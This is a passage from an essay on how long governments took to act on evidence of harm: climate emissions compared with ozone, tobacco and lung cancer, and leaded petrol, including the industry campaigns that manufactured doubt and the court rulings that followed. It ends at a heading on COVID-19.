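The delay could reasonably be measured from a date earlier or later than 1979, and hindsight affects the choice. But even measured from 1990, when governments had an international assessment, the delay before a sustained fall in emissions is at least 36 years.

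### Have global emissions peaked?

It is too early to say that global CO₂ emissions have begun to fall. In November 2026, the Global Carbon Project projected that fossil CO₂ emissions would fall by 0.4 per cent that year, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives an uncertainty range from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent, so fossil emissions could still rise. Emissions from land use were expected to rise, partly because of peat fires in Southeast Asia, and this would take total CO₂ emissions from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. Katz-Rosene's *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (2026) identifies that total as the highest of any year in history.

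The cause of the fossil-fuel dip is another reason for caution. Oil emissions were on course to drop by 1.9 per cent, probably because the conflict in Iran disrupted supply and raised prices, while coal emissions were still rising. Glen Peters, one of the scientists on the project, said that a one-year drop "is not a peak unless it is driven by structural change". There has been some structural change, with solar, wind and electric vehicles meeting two-thirds of the growth in energy demand. They would have to grow faster to meet all of it and begin displacing the fossil fuels already in use.

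UNEP's Emissions Gap Report put greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of CO₂, about 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), UNEP considered the estimate too uncertain to show whether emissions were falling, levelling off or peaking. Part of the decline came from less severe wildfires.

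National figures also swing too much for one year to mean a great deal. In 2025 the largest increase was in the United States, where coal power rebounded, while India's emissions fell, as Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* reported from UNEP's preliminary data. For 2026 the Global Carbon Project expected fossil CO₂ emissions to fall by 1.3 per cent in the United States and to rise by 4.4 per cent in India. (UNEP's figures include other greenhouse gases, so the two sets are not strictly comparable.)

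Even if emissions peaked, most of the cuts would still have to be made. UNEP now says that the world will exceed 1.5°C of warming. To exceed it by as little as possible, emissions would have to be 45 per cent below their 2025 level by 2035. If countries kept all their pledges, emissions would fall by 11 to 15 per cent. Current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. UNEP estimates that every five years of CO₂ emissions at the current rate adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. Inger Andersen, UNEP's executive director, said "We procrastinated" in National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*.

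### Why was the response slower than for ozone?

Ozone depletion and climate change are both caused by long-lived gases from many countries. Both do most of their harm to later generations, and no country can solve either problem alone. But governments reversed their positions from one to the other. The United States pressed for strict limits on CFCs and then rejected the Kyoto Protocol. Britain and other European countries wanted to wait for more evidence on CFCs and then supported limits on greenhouse gases.

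The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), argues that perceived national costs and benefits explain this reversal. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had made the cuts alone, the estimated benefits would have been $1,373 billion. Prominent analyses of the Kyoto Protocol found that its costs to the United States would far exceed its benefits to the country.

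The exact sums deserve some scepticism, because they depend on projections of cancer deaths up to 2165 and, as Sunstein concedes, the agency may have wanted the treaty to look good. But his argument holds as long as officials believed roughly similar figures, and there is decent evidence that they did. A separate study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped to end a dispute within the Reagan administration over whether to support strong controls. The theory also explains Britain's change of position better than a general European concern for the environment would. CFC exports mattered to the British economy, whereas its greenhouse gas emissions were already falling because the country was switching from coal to gas for other reasons.

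Some of the costs and benefits were also easier to see for ozone. Skin cancer is a familiar disease, and giving up spray cans is a small sacrifice. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, so cutting their use meant "fundamentally restructuring our carbon-based societies", as a 2010 article in The Foreign Service Journal put it. Daniel Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied to Sunstein that his comparison underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than deplete ozone, and how much wider the remedies must be. Magraw also doubted that cost-benefit analysis could meaningfully apply to climate change. That is a good reason to distrust the estimates as a guide to what governments should have done, though the estimates may still have influenced their decisions.

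A stronger reply to Sunstein is that the low cost of replacing CFCs, which he treats as a reason for the American position, was partly a result of earlier American policy. By his own account, the restrictions of the 1970s gave US companies a strong incentive to innovate and left them with less to lose from a treaty. DuPont and others were also keener to develop substitutes if a treaty would create a world market for them. By the same logic, limiting greenhouse gases looked expensive in 1997 partly because governments had done little to make it cheaper.

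The history of solar power supports this reply. The price fell by roughly 90 per cent in the 2010s, after governments, notably Germany's, had subsidised early buyers and Chinese manufacturers had expanded production. Earlier support would probably have made solar power cheap sooner, but nobody knows by how many years, because the price depended on progress in manufacturing and materials as well as on demand. Electricity storage was a separate problem.

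Another common explanation is free-riding. A country with 2 per cent of world emissions pays the full cost of its own cuts but receives only a small part of the benefit, so it gains by letting others act. If every country does this, all are worse off than if they had agreed to cut together. Ozone was an easier case because the United States stood to gain even from acting alone. Free-riding is consistent with the weakness of the climate treaties, and the Senate's objection to exempting developing countries was partly a complaint about it. But free-riding cannot explain everything. European countries kept to Kyoto after the United States had rejected it. Some of the analyses that Sunstein cites also found that the United States would lose from Kyoto even if every party complied, so perfect enforcement of the same terms would not have persuaded it to join.

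The long life of energy systems also slows the fall in emissions after a government decides to act. A coal-fired power station can run for 40 years or more, and closing it early wastes money its owners have already spent. This explains less of the delay since 1979, because most of the power stations running then have since reached the end of their working lives and needed replacing anyway. Many owners chose fossil fuels again, and China built most of its coal plants after 2000. The change can be much faster. In France, nuclear power went from less than a tenth of electricity in the mid-1970s to about three-quarters by 1990. Long-lived equipment does make delay more harmful, since a plant that opens during a delay may still be burning coal decades after the delay ends.

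Finally, companies worked to make the science look weaker than it was. In 1989 oil, coal, car and other firms formed the Global Climate Coalition, which questioned the evidence for human-caused warming and lobbied against Kyoto. Tobacco companies had by then kept up a similar campaign for more than 30 years. Such campaigns can't explain much of the delay in the first decade, when few governments were proposing limits to oppose. CFC makers had also attacked the science, and a DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the ozone theory was "purely speculative". They gave up once they could see a market in substitutes. Coal and oil companies had no such replacement to sell, so they had more reason to continue. The campaign against climate science probably lengthened the delay in the United States, but it is hard to say by how much, because the same companies were also arguing that limits would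 cost too much.

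## How long did it take to act on tobacco?

In 1950 two large studies, one British and one American, linked smoking to lung cancer. Neither country took a binding measure for 15 years. In 1965 Britain ended cigarette advertising on television, and the US Congress voted to require a warning on every packet. A global tobacco treaty took 53 years, and Britain's ban on selling tobacco to the next generation takes effect on 1 January 2027, 76 years after the studies.

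Tobacco is also the best-documented case of companies attacking the evidence against their own product, because lawsuits in the 1990s forced them to release millions of pages of internal documents.

### The studies

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis. Others suspected tobacco, or exhaust fumes and dust from tarred roads. Traffic and smoking had both grown over the same decades, so the trend alone could not show which was the cause.

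A case-control study was the quickest way to test whether smoking was linked to lung cancer. In such a study, researchers compare the pasts of people who have a disease (the cases) with those of similar people who do not (the controls). In 1939 the German doctor Franz Hermann Müller compared 86 men with lung cancer to 86 healthy men of similar ages. He found 56 heavy smokers among the patients and 31 among the healthy men. In 1943 Eberhard Schairer and Erich Schöniger got a similar result in Jena. Few foreign researchers read either paper during the war, and the Nazi government's campaign against smoking hurt the papers' reputation afterwards.

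The British study was much more careful. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) compared 709 people with lung cancer, interviewed in 20 London hospitals, with 709 patients who did not have cancer. Each pair matched in sex and age group, and usually came from the same hospital. Among the men, 2 of the 649 with lung cancer had never smoked regularly, against 27 of the 649 controls. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million times. The smokers with lung cancer also tended to smoke more, with 26 per cent having smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, against 13.5 per cent of the smokers without it. A few months earlier in the United States, Wynder and Graham had reported on 605 men with the disease in *Tobacco smoking as a possible etiologic factor in bronchiogenic carcinoma*.

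| Case-control study | Non-smokers among men with lung cancer | Non-smokers among men without it |
|---|---|---|
| Müller, 1939 | 3.5% | 16.3% |
| Schairer and Schöniger, 1943 | about 3% | about 16% |
| Wynder and Graham, 1950 | 1.3% | 14.6% |
| Doll and Hill, 1950 | 0.3% | 4.2% |

(The studies defined a non-smoker differently, so the figures in each row are comparable but those in each column are not.)

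Case-control studies depend on memory, and a badly chosen control group can create a false difference. Doll and Hill interviewed 50 controls again after six months and found their answers reliable enough to show general trends. Patients with lung cancer said they inhaled slightly less often than the controls did, an awkward result that the *British Medical Journal* called unexpected in its editorial *Cigarettes and cancer* (1950).

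A cohort study avoids the problem of memory because researchers record the habits of healthy people, then wait to see who falls ill. Doll and Hill wrote to Britain's doctors, and 40,701 joined a study that followed them for 50 years, according to *Epidemiological science and cancer control*. The first results came quickly, in *The Mortality of Doctors in Relation to Their Smoking Habits* (Doll and Hill, 1954). Only 36 of the doctors had died of lung cancer, but none of them was a non-smoker, and the death rate rose with the amount smoked. An American Cancer Society study of about 188,000 men soon produced similar results.

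By 1964 there were 24 case-control studies and seven cohort studies of lung cancer, and all 31 linked the disease to smoking (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006, *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*). In the combined cohorts, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers.

### Fisher's objection

R. A. Fisher, who founded much of modern statistics, accepted that smokers got more lung cancer but denied that this proved smoking caused it. From 1957 he argued that an inherited trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop the disease. He also emphasized a survey finding that smokers with lung cancer were slightly less likely than other smokers to say they inhaled. Fisher smoked a pipe and took consulting fees from the tobacco industry, but his objection deserved an answer whatever his motives. Nobody could settle the question by experiment,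 because that would have meant randomly assigning teenagers to smoke for 40 years.

Jerome Cornfield, a statistician at the US National Institutes of Health, and five colleagues answered him in 1959. Suppose that smoking is harmless and a gene causes the cancer. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who carry the gene and p₀ the share of non-smokers. Let a be the risk of cancer with the gene and b the risk without it. Smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' risk is then

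R = [p₁a + (1 − p₁)b] / [p₀a + (1 − p₀)b]

R is largest when people without the gene never get the disease (b = 0), and it then equals p₁/p₀. If half of smokers and a quarter of non-smokers carried the gene, the gene could at most double smokers' risk. Cornfield's group took smokers' risk to be nine times that of non-smokers, so the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody had found a trait like that.

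Fisher's theory also failed to explain why lung cancer had become so much more common within a few decades, since genes do not change that fast. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, this failure discredited the theory in the 1950s, and a direct test on identical twins, one a smoker and the other not, came only in 1996. A few scientists remained unconvinced for much longer. Burch (1977), in *The Biology of Cancer*, was still arguing that recorded deaths had risen at the same time in men and women, even though women took up cigarettes about 30 years after men.

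As for inhaling, the later studies found that smokers who inhaled were at greater risk after all.

### From the evidence to the laws

The authoritative assessment is hard to date because official bodies kept repeating it. In 1957 a study group that included members of the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute concluded "beyond a reasonable doubt" that cigarettes were a cause of the rise in lung cancer. Britain's Medical Research Council reached much the same view that year. The US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, issued statements in 1957 and 1959, but none of these findings led to a law.

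In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians published a report for the general public, *Smoking and Health*, which called for higher tobacco taxes and limits on advertising and public smoking. In the United States, four health organisations had written to President Kennedy in June 1961 that the evidence already justified action. Surgeon General Luther Terry commissioned another review first. He invited medical associations, government agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, to strike any name from a list of about 150 candidates for the panel, and he left out everyone who had taken a public position on smoking.

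The committee's ten remaining members reported in January 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Parascandola and colleagues note that campaigners had seen the committee as a delaying tactic. It did add two and a half years, counted from the letter to Kennedy, and it came to the same conclusion as earlier groups had in 1957. But because the industry had approved the members, it could hardly call them biased.

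Congress required a warning label on cigarette packs in 1965. The label was milder than the one the Federal Trade Commission had proposed, and the same law stopped states from requiring anything stronger. Cigarette advertising on American television and radio ended in January 1971. In 1998 the largest manufacturers settled lawsuits by 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, restrict their marketing and close the Tobacco Institute. The United States signed the World Health Organization's 2003 tobacco convention but has never ratified it.

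| Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Case-control studies, 1950 | UK television advertising ban, 1965 | 15 years |
| US study group, 1957 | US warning labels appear, 1966 | 9 years |
| Surgeon General's committee, 1964 | US warning labels appear, 1966 | 2 years |
| Surgeon General's committee, 1964 | US broadcast advertising ban, 1971 | 7 years |
| Case-control studies, 1950 | Steady fall in cigarettes per US adult, from 1973 | 23 years |
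| Case-control studies, 1950 | WHO convention adopted, 2003 | 53 years |

Counting the delay from 1950 is a little harsh on governments, since the best studies then had obvious weaknesses and no cohort study had confirmed their findings. By 1957 governments no longer had that excuse. The Dutch researcher Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, set out a sensible standard for acting. Mathematical proof would never come, he wrote, so action required strong signs that smoking was an important cause and a low probability that something else was the main one. He pointed out that every attempt to show smoking was not to blame had failed, and that each further failure made another explanation less likely.

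### How companies manufactured doubt

In late 1953 Evarts Graham, who had co-written the American study, announced that he and Ernst Wynder had produced cancer in mice with tobacco tar. He said in TIME's *Beyond Any Doubt* that this proved "beyond any doubt" that something in cigarette smoke could cause cancer. The heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York that December and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton.

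On 4 January 1954, US tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that experiments on mice were inconclusive, that lung cancer had many possible causes and that scientists disagreed about them. They also promised to put people's health above every other consideration and to pay for research.

The companies' argument worked because much of it was true. Results in mice do not always apply to people, and scientists did disagree. But the companies misleadingly presented the ordinary uncertainty around any single study as uncertainty about whether smoking was harmful. Their research committee then spent hundreds of millions of dollars over four decades. It funded plenty of respectable science, but favoured subjects such as heredity and viruses over the effects of smoking. This gave the companies other causes of disease to point to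 and experts who were grateful for the funding, and it let them say that research was still under way.

Tobacco companies expressed less doubt in private than in public. British tobacco scientists who toured American laboratories in 1958 reported that nearly everyone they met, including people in the industry, believed that smoking caused lung cancer. A 1969 memo from the manufacturer Brown & Williamson summarized the strategy of public doubt as "Doubt is our product." The company's chief lawyer had written in 1963 that nicotine was addictive, but in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed it was not.

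The tobacco companies could call for more research indefinitely because they never said what finding would satisfy them. In 1965, a year after the Surgeon General's report, a cancer doctor told Congress to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes him for comparison with recent arguments against regulating AI. In 2003, British American Tobacco was still claiming that science had not established how smoking causes disease, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*.

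### How much of the delay did the industry cause?

In 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the main tobacco companies had conspired for about 50 years to deceive the public about the dangers and addictiveness of smoking. An appeals court upheld most of her decision. But she was deciding whether the companies had committed fraud, so she did not have to work out how much sooner people would have quit, or Congress would have acted, if the companies had told the truth.

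The tobacco industry can't be responsible for the first three years of the delay, because its campaign had not begun. *When truth is unwelcome* (Thun, 2005) reports that Doll recalled a "great reluctance" among cancer researchers and doctors to accept the 1950 findings. Many of them smoked, and few had any training in statistics. *Medicine and the Public*, a history of the Royal College's report, describes how the pathologist Ernest Kennaway had linked cigarettes to lung cancer in the 1940s but persuaded few people, because doctors did not yet regard statistical correlations as a legitimate explanation.

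Britain's record also makes it hard to blame the companies for all of the later delay. In February 1954, a month after the Frank Statement, the health minister Iain Macleod told Parliament that his advisers regarded the link as established. His government did not dispute the science, but it proposed no restrictions. Tobacco duty supplied roughly a seventh of its revenue, and about 80 per cent of British men smoked (Kinlen 2005, *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*). Most politicians thought smoking was a personal choice. Britain adopted its first binding measure in the same year as America.

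China and Japan, where the state owned the tobacco business, were slow to restrict cigarettes. Their finance officials depended on the income, so the business had little need of a private lobby to protect it.

Addiction mattered more once governments had begun to act. Doll and Hill noted in 1950 that many people cut down when Britain raised tobacco duty sharply in 1947, but within months were smoking as much as before, or nearly as much. Norway banned all tobacco advertising in 1975, but about a third of its adults still smoked daily in the late 1990s.

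The Norwegian ban also shows how much politics could matter. Britain had the same evidence but did not completely ban tobacco advertising until 2003, 28 years after Norway, following long resistance from manufacturers and the sports they sponsored.

In the United States, a reasonable upper limit on how long the industry delayed the first binding measure is nine years, the time between the 1957 study group and the first labels. The true figure is probably lower, since Britain took just as long. The industry was probably responsible for more of the delay after 1965, when it had specific laws to weaken and was still telling smokers that the case against cigarettes was unproven, but nobody has a good way to measure its share.

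### Smoking today and the generational bans

About one in ten American adults now smokes, down from 42 per cent in 1965. The figure for England is 10.3 per cent, or 4.8 million people, according to *New year, new smokefree future*, a December 2026 press release from the British anti-smoking charity ASH. But about 1.2 billion people worldwide still use tobacco, and the World Health Organization estimates that it kills more than 7 million a year.

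The newest laws aim to end tobacco sales gradually by banning sales to anyone born after a set date. New Zealand passed the first national ban of this kind in 2022, but a new government repealed it in 2024 before it took effect. The Maldives has enforced one since November 2025 for anyone born in 2007 or later. Hameed (2026) reports in *A WHO rate, unseen studies and a U-turn* that the Maldivian parliament then cut import duties in July 2026, which should halve the price of a packet of cigarettes. The president said that high prices were pushing smokers towards more harmful products.

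In Britain, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government proposed in October 2023 to ban shops from ever selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. Labour took up the proposal after winning the 2024 election, and the bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026). The ban starts in January 2027. Smoking itself will remain legal. Opponents object that the law treats adults unequally by date of birth and overrides personal choice, and they expect a black market.

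The European Union is moving more slowly. Its planned revision of tobacco rules stalled in November 2026 after the European Commission's scrutiny board rejected the impact assessment for a second time, according to Tobacco Reporter's *EU Commission Watchdog Rejects Tobacco Impact Assessment* (2026). The board reportedly questioned whether the measures were proportionate and how they would affect tax revenue.

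The British government expects its ban to cut smoking among people aged 14 to 30 from 11.2 per cent in 2023 to almost nothing by 2050. Rigley's *Last generation of smokers* gives the official estimate that the ban will prevent 154,800 deaths in England by 2100. Smoking now kills about 60,000 people a year there, so the ban would prevent about two and a half years' worth of deaths over more than seven decades. The estimate is low because smoking mostly kills people late in life, even if they started young, and because the ban does not apply to anyone who can already buy cigarettes legally.

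## How long did it take to remove lead from petrol?

American drivers could buy leaded petrol from February 1923 until the end of 1995, apart from about a year in the mid-1920s. A chemist warned the US Public Health Service about it before the first sale, but the first federal limit on lead in petrol to protect health came in 1973, 51 years after the warning. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

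Much of the delay in removing lead from petrol came before there was strong evidence of harm, because for about four decades hardly anyone outside the industry studied whether small amounts of lead were harming the public. With tobacco, by contrast, governments had strong evidence long before they acted.

### Why oil companies added lead

In a petrol engine, a piston squeezes a mixture of fuel and air before a spark lights it. Squeezing harder gets more power from the same fuel, but too much pressure makes part of the mixture ignite by itself. This is knock, which wastes power and can damage the engine. In 1921 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that a small dose of tetraethyl lead, an oily liquid, prevented it. (Midgley later led the team that developed CFCs.)

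Alcohol, like lead, could stop engine knock, and rival oil companies were selling high-octane petrol made by a different refining process, according to Environmental History's *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*. But General Motors and its partners held the patents on lead as a fuel additive. Kovarik (2005) writes in *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* that industry executives falsely claimed to have no alternative.

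Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Large doses caused stomach cramps, paralysis and death, and the American doctor Alice Hamilton had documented such cases in factories. Nobody knew whether the much smaller amounts in exhaust fumes would hurt people in the street.

### The deaths of 1924 and the seven-month study

In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the Public Health Service that leaded petrol could be "a serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would stay low over busy roads. *A 'gift of God'* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reconstructs the response from government letters. One official suggested an investigation, but the head of the division that would have done it objected that it might take a year and that ordinary use would reveal any danger. The Surgeon General then asked the manufacturers, and Midgley replied that they had no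 experimental data but expected the average street to contain too little lead to detect.

After sales began, General Motors paid the federal Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust. By August 1924 the contract gave the Ethyl Corporation, which marketed the additive, the right to approve the results before publication.

That October, lead poisoning killed five of the 49 people who worked in a unit at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey and gave 35 others tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Reporters later found more than 300 cases at a DuPont plant, which its workers called "the House of the Butterflies" because so many of them had hallucinated insects. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines released preliminary findings that the public was in little danger. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned leaded petrol anyway.

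The US Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, and Ethyl suspended sales of its lead additive that month. He told the delegates that no federal law would let the Public Health Service stop sales, even if they found the additive harmful. Frank Howard of Ethyl called it an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Neither side had good data on the health effects of exhaust, because the workers who had died had handled the concentrated additive.

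The conference asked for a committee of experts, which had about seven months to report. The committee examined 252 men in Ohio: drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol, others who did not, and men from two factories with heavy lead dust. In January 1926 it found "no good grounds" for banning leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use.

The study could not have settled the matter, because the drivers had used the fuel for two years at most and the sample included no children. The committee warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and urged Congress to pay for further research. Sales resumed in June 1926, but the government did not carry out that research. Given the evidence it had, the committee could reasonably decline to recommend a ban. The decision to abandon research that the committee had called essential is much harder to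 defend.

### Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe, a doctor whom General Motors had hired in 1924, told the conference that if anyone showed that leaded petrol was an actual danger to the public, the company would stop distributing it "from that moment". Until then, he said, it was too useful to discard on the basis of opinion. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes how this became the working rule for decades, with lead treated as safe until its critics proved harm.

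Kehoe's promise looks like a trigger commitment, but he never specified what finding would be enough or who would judge it. The industry also controlled most of the research that might have produced such a finding. It built and equipped Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid his salary, except for one dollar a year from the university. In 1966 Kehoe told a Senate committee that makers and distributors of lead additives had financed most of the research on lead in the general population. The lead industry had few independent findings to dispute, unlike tobacco companies, which had to manufacture doubt about other people's findings.

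Kehoe's experiments on volunteers suggested that the body usually excretes as much lead as it takes in. He concluded that some lead in the body was normal, and that young children did not develop lead poisoning below about 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. But he defined poisoning by its clinical symptoms, so a child who only learned more slowly would not have counted as poisoned.

Henderson wanted the opposite rule, under which nobody could sell such a substance until someone had proved it harmless. The industry replied that nobody can prove a substance completely safe. That is a fair objection to demanding absolute proof, but it does not justify assuming safety after a seven-month study.

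### Patterson's natural levels

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, had used lead to calculate the age of the Earth. Lead contamination kept spoiling his samples, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory and began investigating where the lead came from. In 1965 he published estimates of how much lead there would be without industry. He put the natural level in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre. City air contained more than 1 microgram, over 2,000 times as much, and the average American's body contained about 100 times the natural amount.

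Patterson's estimates undermined the idea that typical lead levels were natural and therefore safe. They also showed why comparing groups of Americans might reveal little, since everyone had been exposed. But Patterson had not shown that the lead was making people ill. He argued that severe poisoning was one end of a continuum, and that lower doses probably did harm that doctors could not detect.

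Part of the delay before Patterson was technical. According to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, reliable methods for measuring very small amounts of lead became widely available only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. A researcher in 1940 would have struggled to do the studies that later proved important, although more independent funding might have produced the methods sooner.

### Two rules for two reasons

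The 1970 Clean Air Act gave the new US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to limit fuel additives that "will endanger" public health. In 1973 the EPA made two rules about lead, only one of which concerned lead's effect on health.

The other rule protected the catalytic converter, a device that turns carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in the exhaust into less harmful gases. Car makers needed converters to meet new pollution limits. Lead coats the metals in a converter that drive these reactions and soon makes it useless, so the EPA required large petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from July 1974. Leaded petrol would therefore have declined as old cars wore out, even if lead had been harmless to people.

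In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) describe drafting the health rule, which was meant to cut lead from older cars as well. Both were in their first full-time jobs, and they think the agency gave them the task partly because nobody else was available. The health department opposed them, and some public health scientists feared that a campaign against leaded petrol would draw money away from removing lead paint. The 1973 oil embargo made their task harder, because refiners would need more crude oil to replace the lost octane. Opponents warned that as many as 50 refineries might close, but only one did, a small and old one.

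Bridbord and Hanson thought Patterson was probably right but avoided relying on his work. His figures could not show how much a given cut in petrol lead would help, and the industry had spent years attacking his research. They used newer studies instead, including some with evidence that children were swallowing lead in dirt and dust near roads. An environmental group went to court to force a decision, and the EPA issued the rule in November 1973. It required refiners to reduce lead to an average of half a gram per gallon of petrol over five years.

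### *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*

The manufacturers sued, and a panel of three appeals judges overturned the rule. The panel required proof that leaded petrol added a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975). The full court reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in March 1976.

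In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that to endanger people is to threaten them with harm, so the EPA did not need to prove that harm had already happened, or even that it was more likely than not. The judges wrote that "awaiting certainty will often allow for only reactive, not preventive, regulation." They treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so a small chance of a grave harm could justify action, just as a large chance of a lesser one could.

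The court also let the EPA consider lead from every source together. If food gave a child 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood and car exhaust gave another 30, the total of 60 would be dangerous, though neither amount would be alone. Under the manufacturers' interpretation, each source could go unregulated because it was not dangerous by itself.

The EPA still had to consider the available evidence, explain its reasoning and assess whether it could control vehicle emissions instead. But it could draw conclusions from suspected links and incomplete data, which would have been dismissed as opinion under Kehoe's rule.

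### Children's teeth and the fall in blood lead

In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman published the best-known study of harm from low doses of lead. He collected baby teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren in two towns near Boston, because teeth store lead for years while a blood test mainly reflects recent exposure. None of the children had obvious lead poisoning. After allowing for differences between their families, Needleman found that 58 children with high lead levels scored on average about 4.5 points lower on an IQ test than 100 children with low levels. Teachers who did not know the children's lead levels also rated those with more lead as more distractible.

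A difference of 4.5 points is hard to notice in one child, but it matters across a population. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, lowering everyone's score by 4.5 points would almost double the share scoring below 70, from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent.

Critics questioned how Needleman chose which children to exclude from the comparison and whether he had allowed enough for family background. These were reasonable objections to a single observational study. In 1991 two psychologists who had worked as expert witnesses for the lead industry accused him of scientific misconduct, but a university hearing cleared him the following year. As Bridbord and Hanson note, later studies supported his conclusions.

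By then the phase-down itself had also produced evidence. Between 1976 and 1980 lead in American petrol fell by roughly half, and average blood lead fell by about 37 per cent at almost the same time. Reductions in lead from food and paint contributed to the longer decline, but the close match made the fall in petrol lead the most likely main cause. Bridbord and Hanson report that studies on six continents later found the same pattern.

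The catalytic converter probably contributed more than the health rule to the fall in the late 1970s. The EPA postponed its half-gram limit until October 1980, while each year's new cars were already using unleaded fuel. But the health rule mattered for older cars, which still used leaded fuel, and it gave countries without converters a reason to cut lead.

Cutting lead also made its effects easier to study. In the 1970s almost every American child had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, so researchers could not compare them with children below that level until the phase-out was under way. Requiring those results before acting would have prevented researchers from obtaining them.

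### The phase-out after 1980

In 1982 the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits as part of its campaign against regulation. The EPA reviewed the new evidence and tightened the limits instead. In 1985, after its economists estimated that the benefits would be several times the costs, it ordered a further cut of about 90 per cent, to a tenth of a gram per gallon of leaded petrol from January 1986. Congress banned leaded fuel for road vehicles from 1 January 1996. The share of young American children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98 per cent between the late 1970s and the period from 1999 to 2002.

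Refiners replaced lead with an additive called MTBE to restore octane. By the end of the 1990s, MTBE had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater (McGarity, 2019, *MTBE*).

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clark's warning, 1922 | First local bans, 1924 (later lifted) | 2 years |
| Clark's warning, 1922 | EPA health rule, 1973 | 51 years |
| Patterson's paper, 1965 | EPA health rule, 1973 | 8 years |
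| EPA health rule, November 1973 | Court upholds it, March 1976 | 2 years 4 months |
| Clark's warning, 1922 | Sustained fall in US petrol lead, mid-1970s | just over 50 years |
| Needleman's study, 1979 | EPA's 90 per cent cut ordered, 1985 | 6 years |
| Clark's warning, 1922 | US road-fuel ban, 1996 | 73 years |
| Clark's warning, 1922 | Algeria stops sales, 2021 | nearly 99 years |

The usual measure of delay, from authoritative assessment to binding rule, is almost meaningless here because the EPA published its finding that lead in petrol endangered health on the same day as the rule. The 51-year figure is also a little unfair, since Clark had little data to support his plausible fear. The evidence for a large reduction probably became decisive between 1965 and 1973, so the delay in deciding was fairly short. But the government might have had decisive evidence much sooner if it had continued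 the 1926 study.

### Leaded aviation fuel

Many small piston-engined aircraft still use leaded fuel, because their engines need very high-octane fuel to prevent knock, which can cause an engine to fail in flight. Jets do not use leaded fuel. According to the engineering firm Hanson, the EPA estimated that piston aircraft emitted about 470 tons of lead in 2017, or 70 per cent of American lead emissions to air. Cars emitted about 200,000 tons a year in the early 1970s.

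In October 2023 the EPA found that lead from these aircraft endangers public health. The National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) says this finding obliges the EPA to propose and issue emission standards. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) updated transition plan, published on 30 July 2026, aims to end the use of leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska. AVweb's *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* reports that the FAA will compare three unleaded fuels until spring 2027 and has not settled a detailed schedule for the later stages. California will ban sales of leaded aviation fuel from January 2031.

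According to AOPA's *FAA refines unleaded fuel transition framework*, the FAA now considers it "not feasible" for a single unleaded fuel to replace leaded fuel in every aircraft without modifications. Inside Climate News reported in *The Clock Is Ticking on Leaded Aviation Fuel* that by August 2026 no unleaded fuel had been widely adopted as a national replacement.

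## How fast did governments act on early COVID-19?

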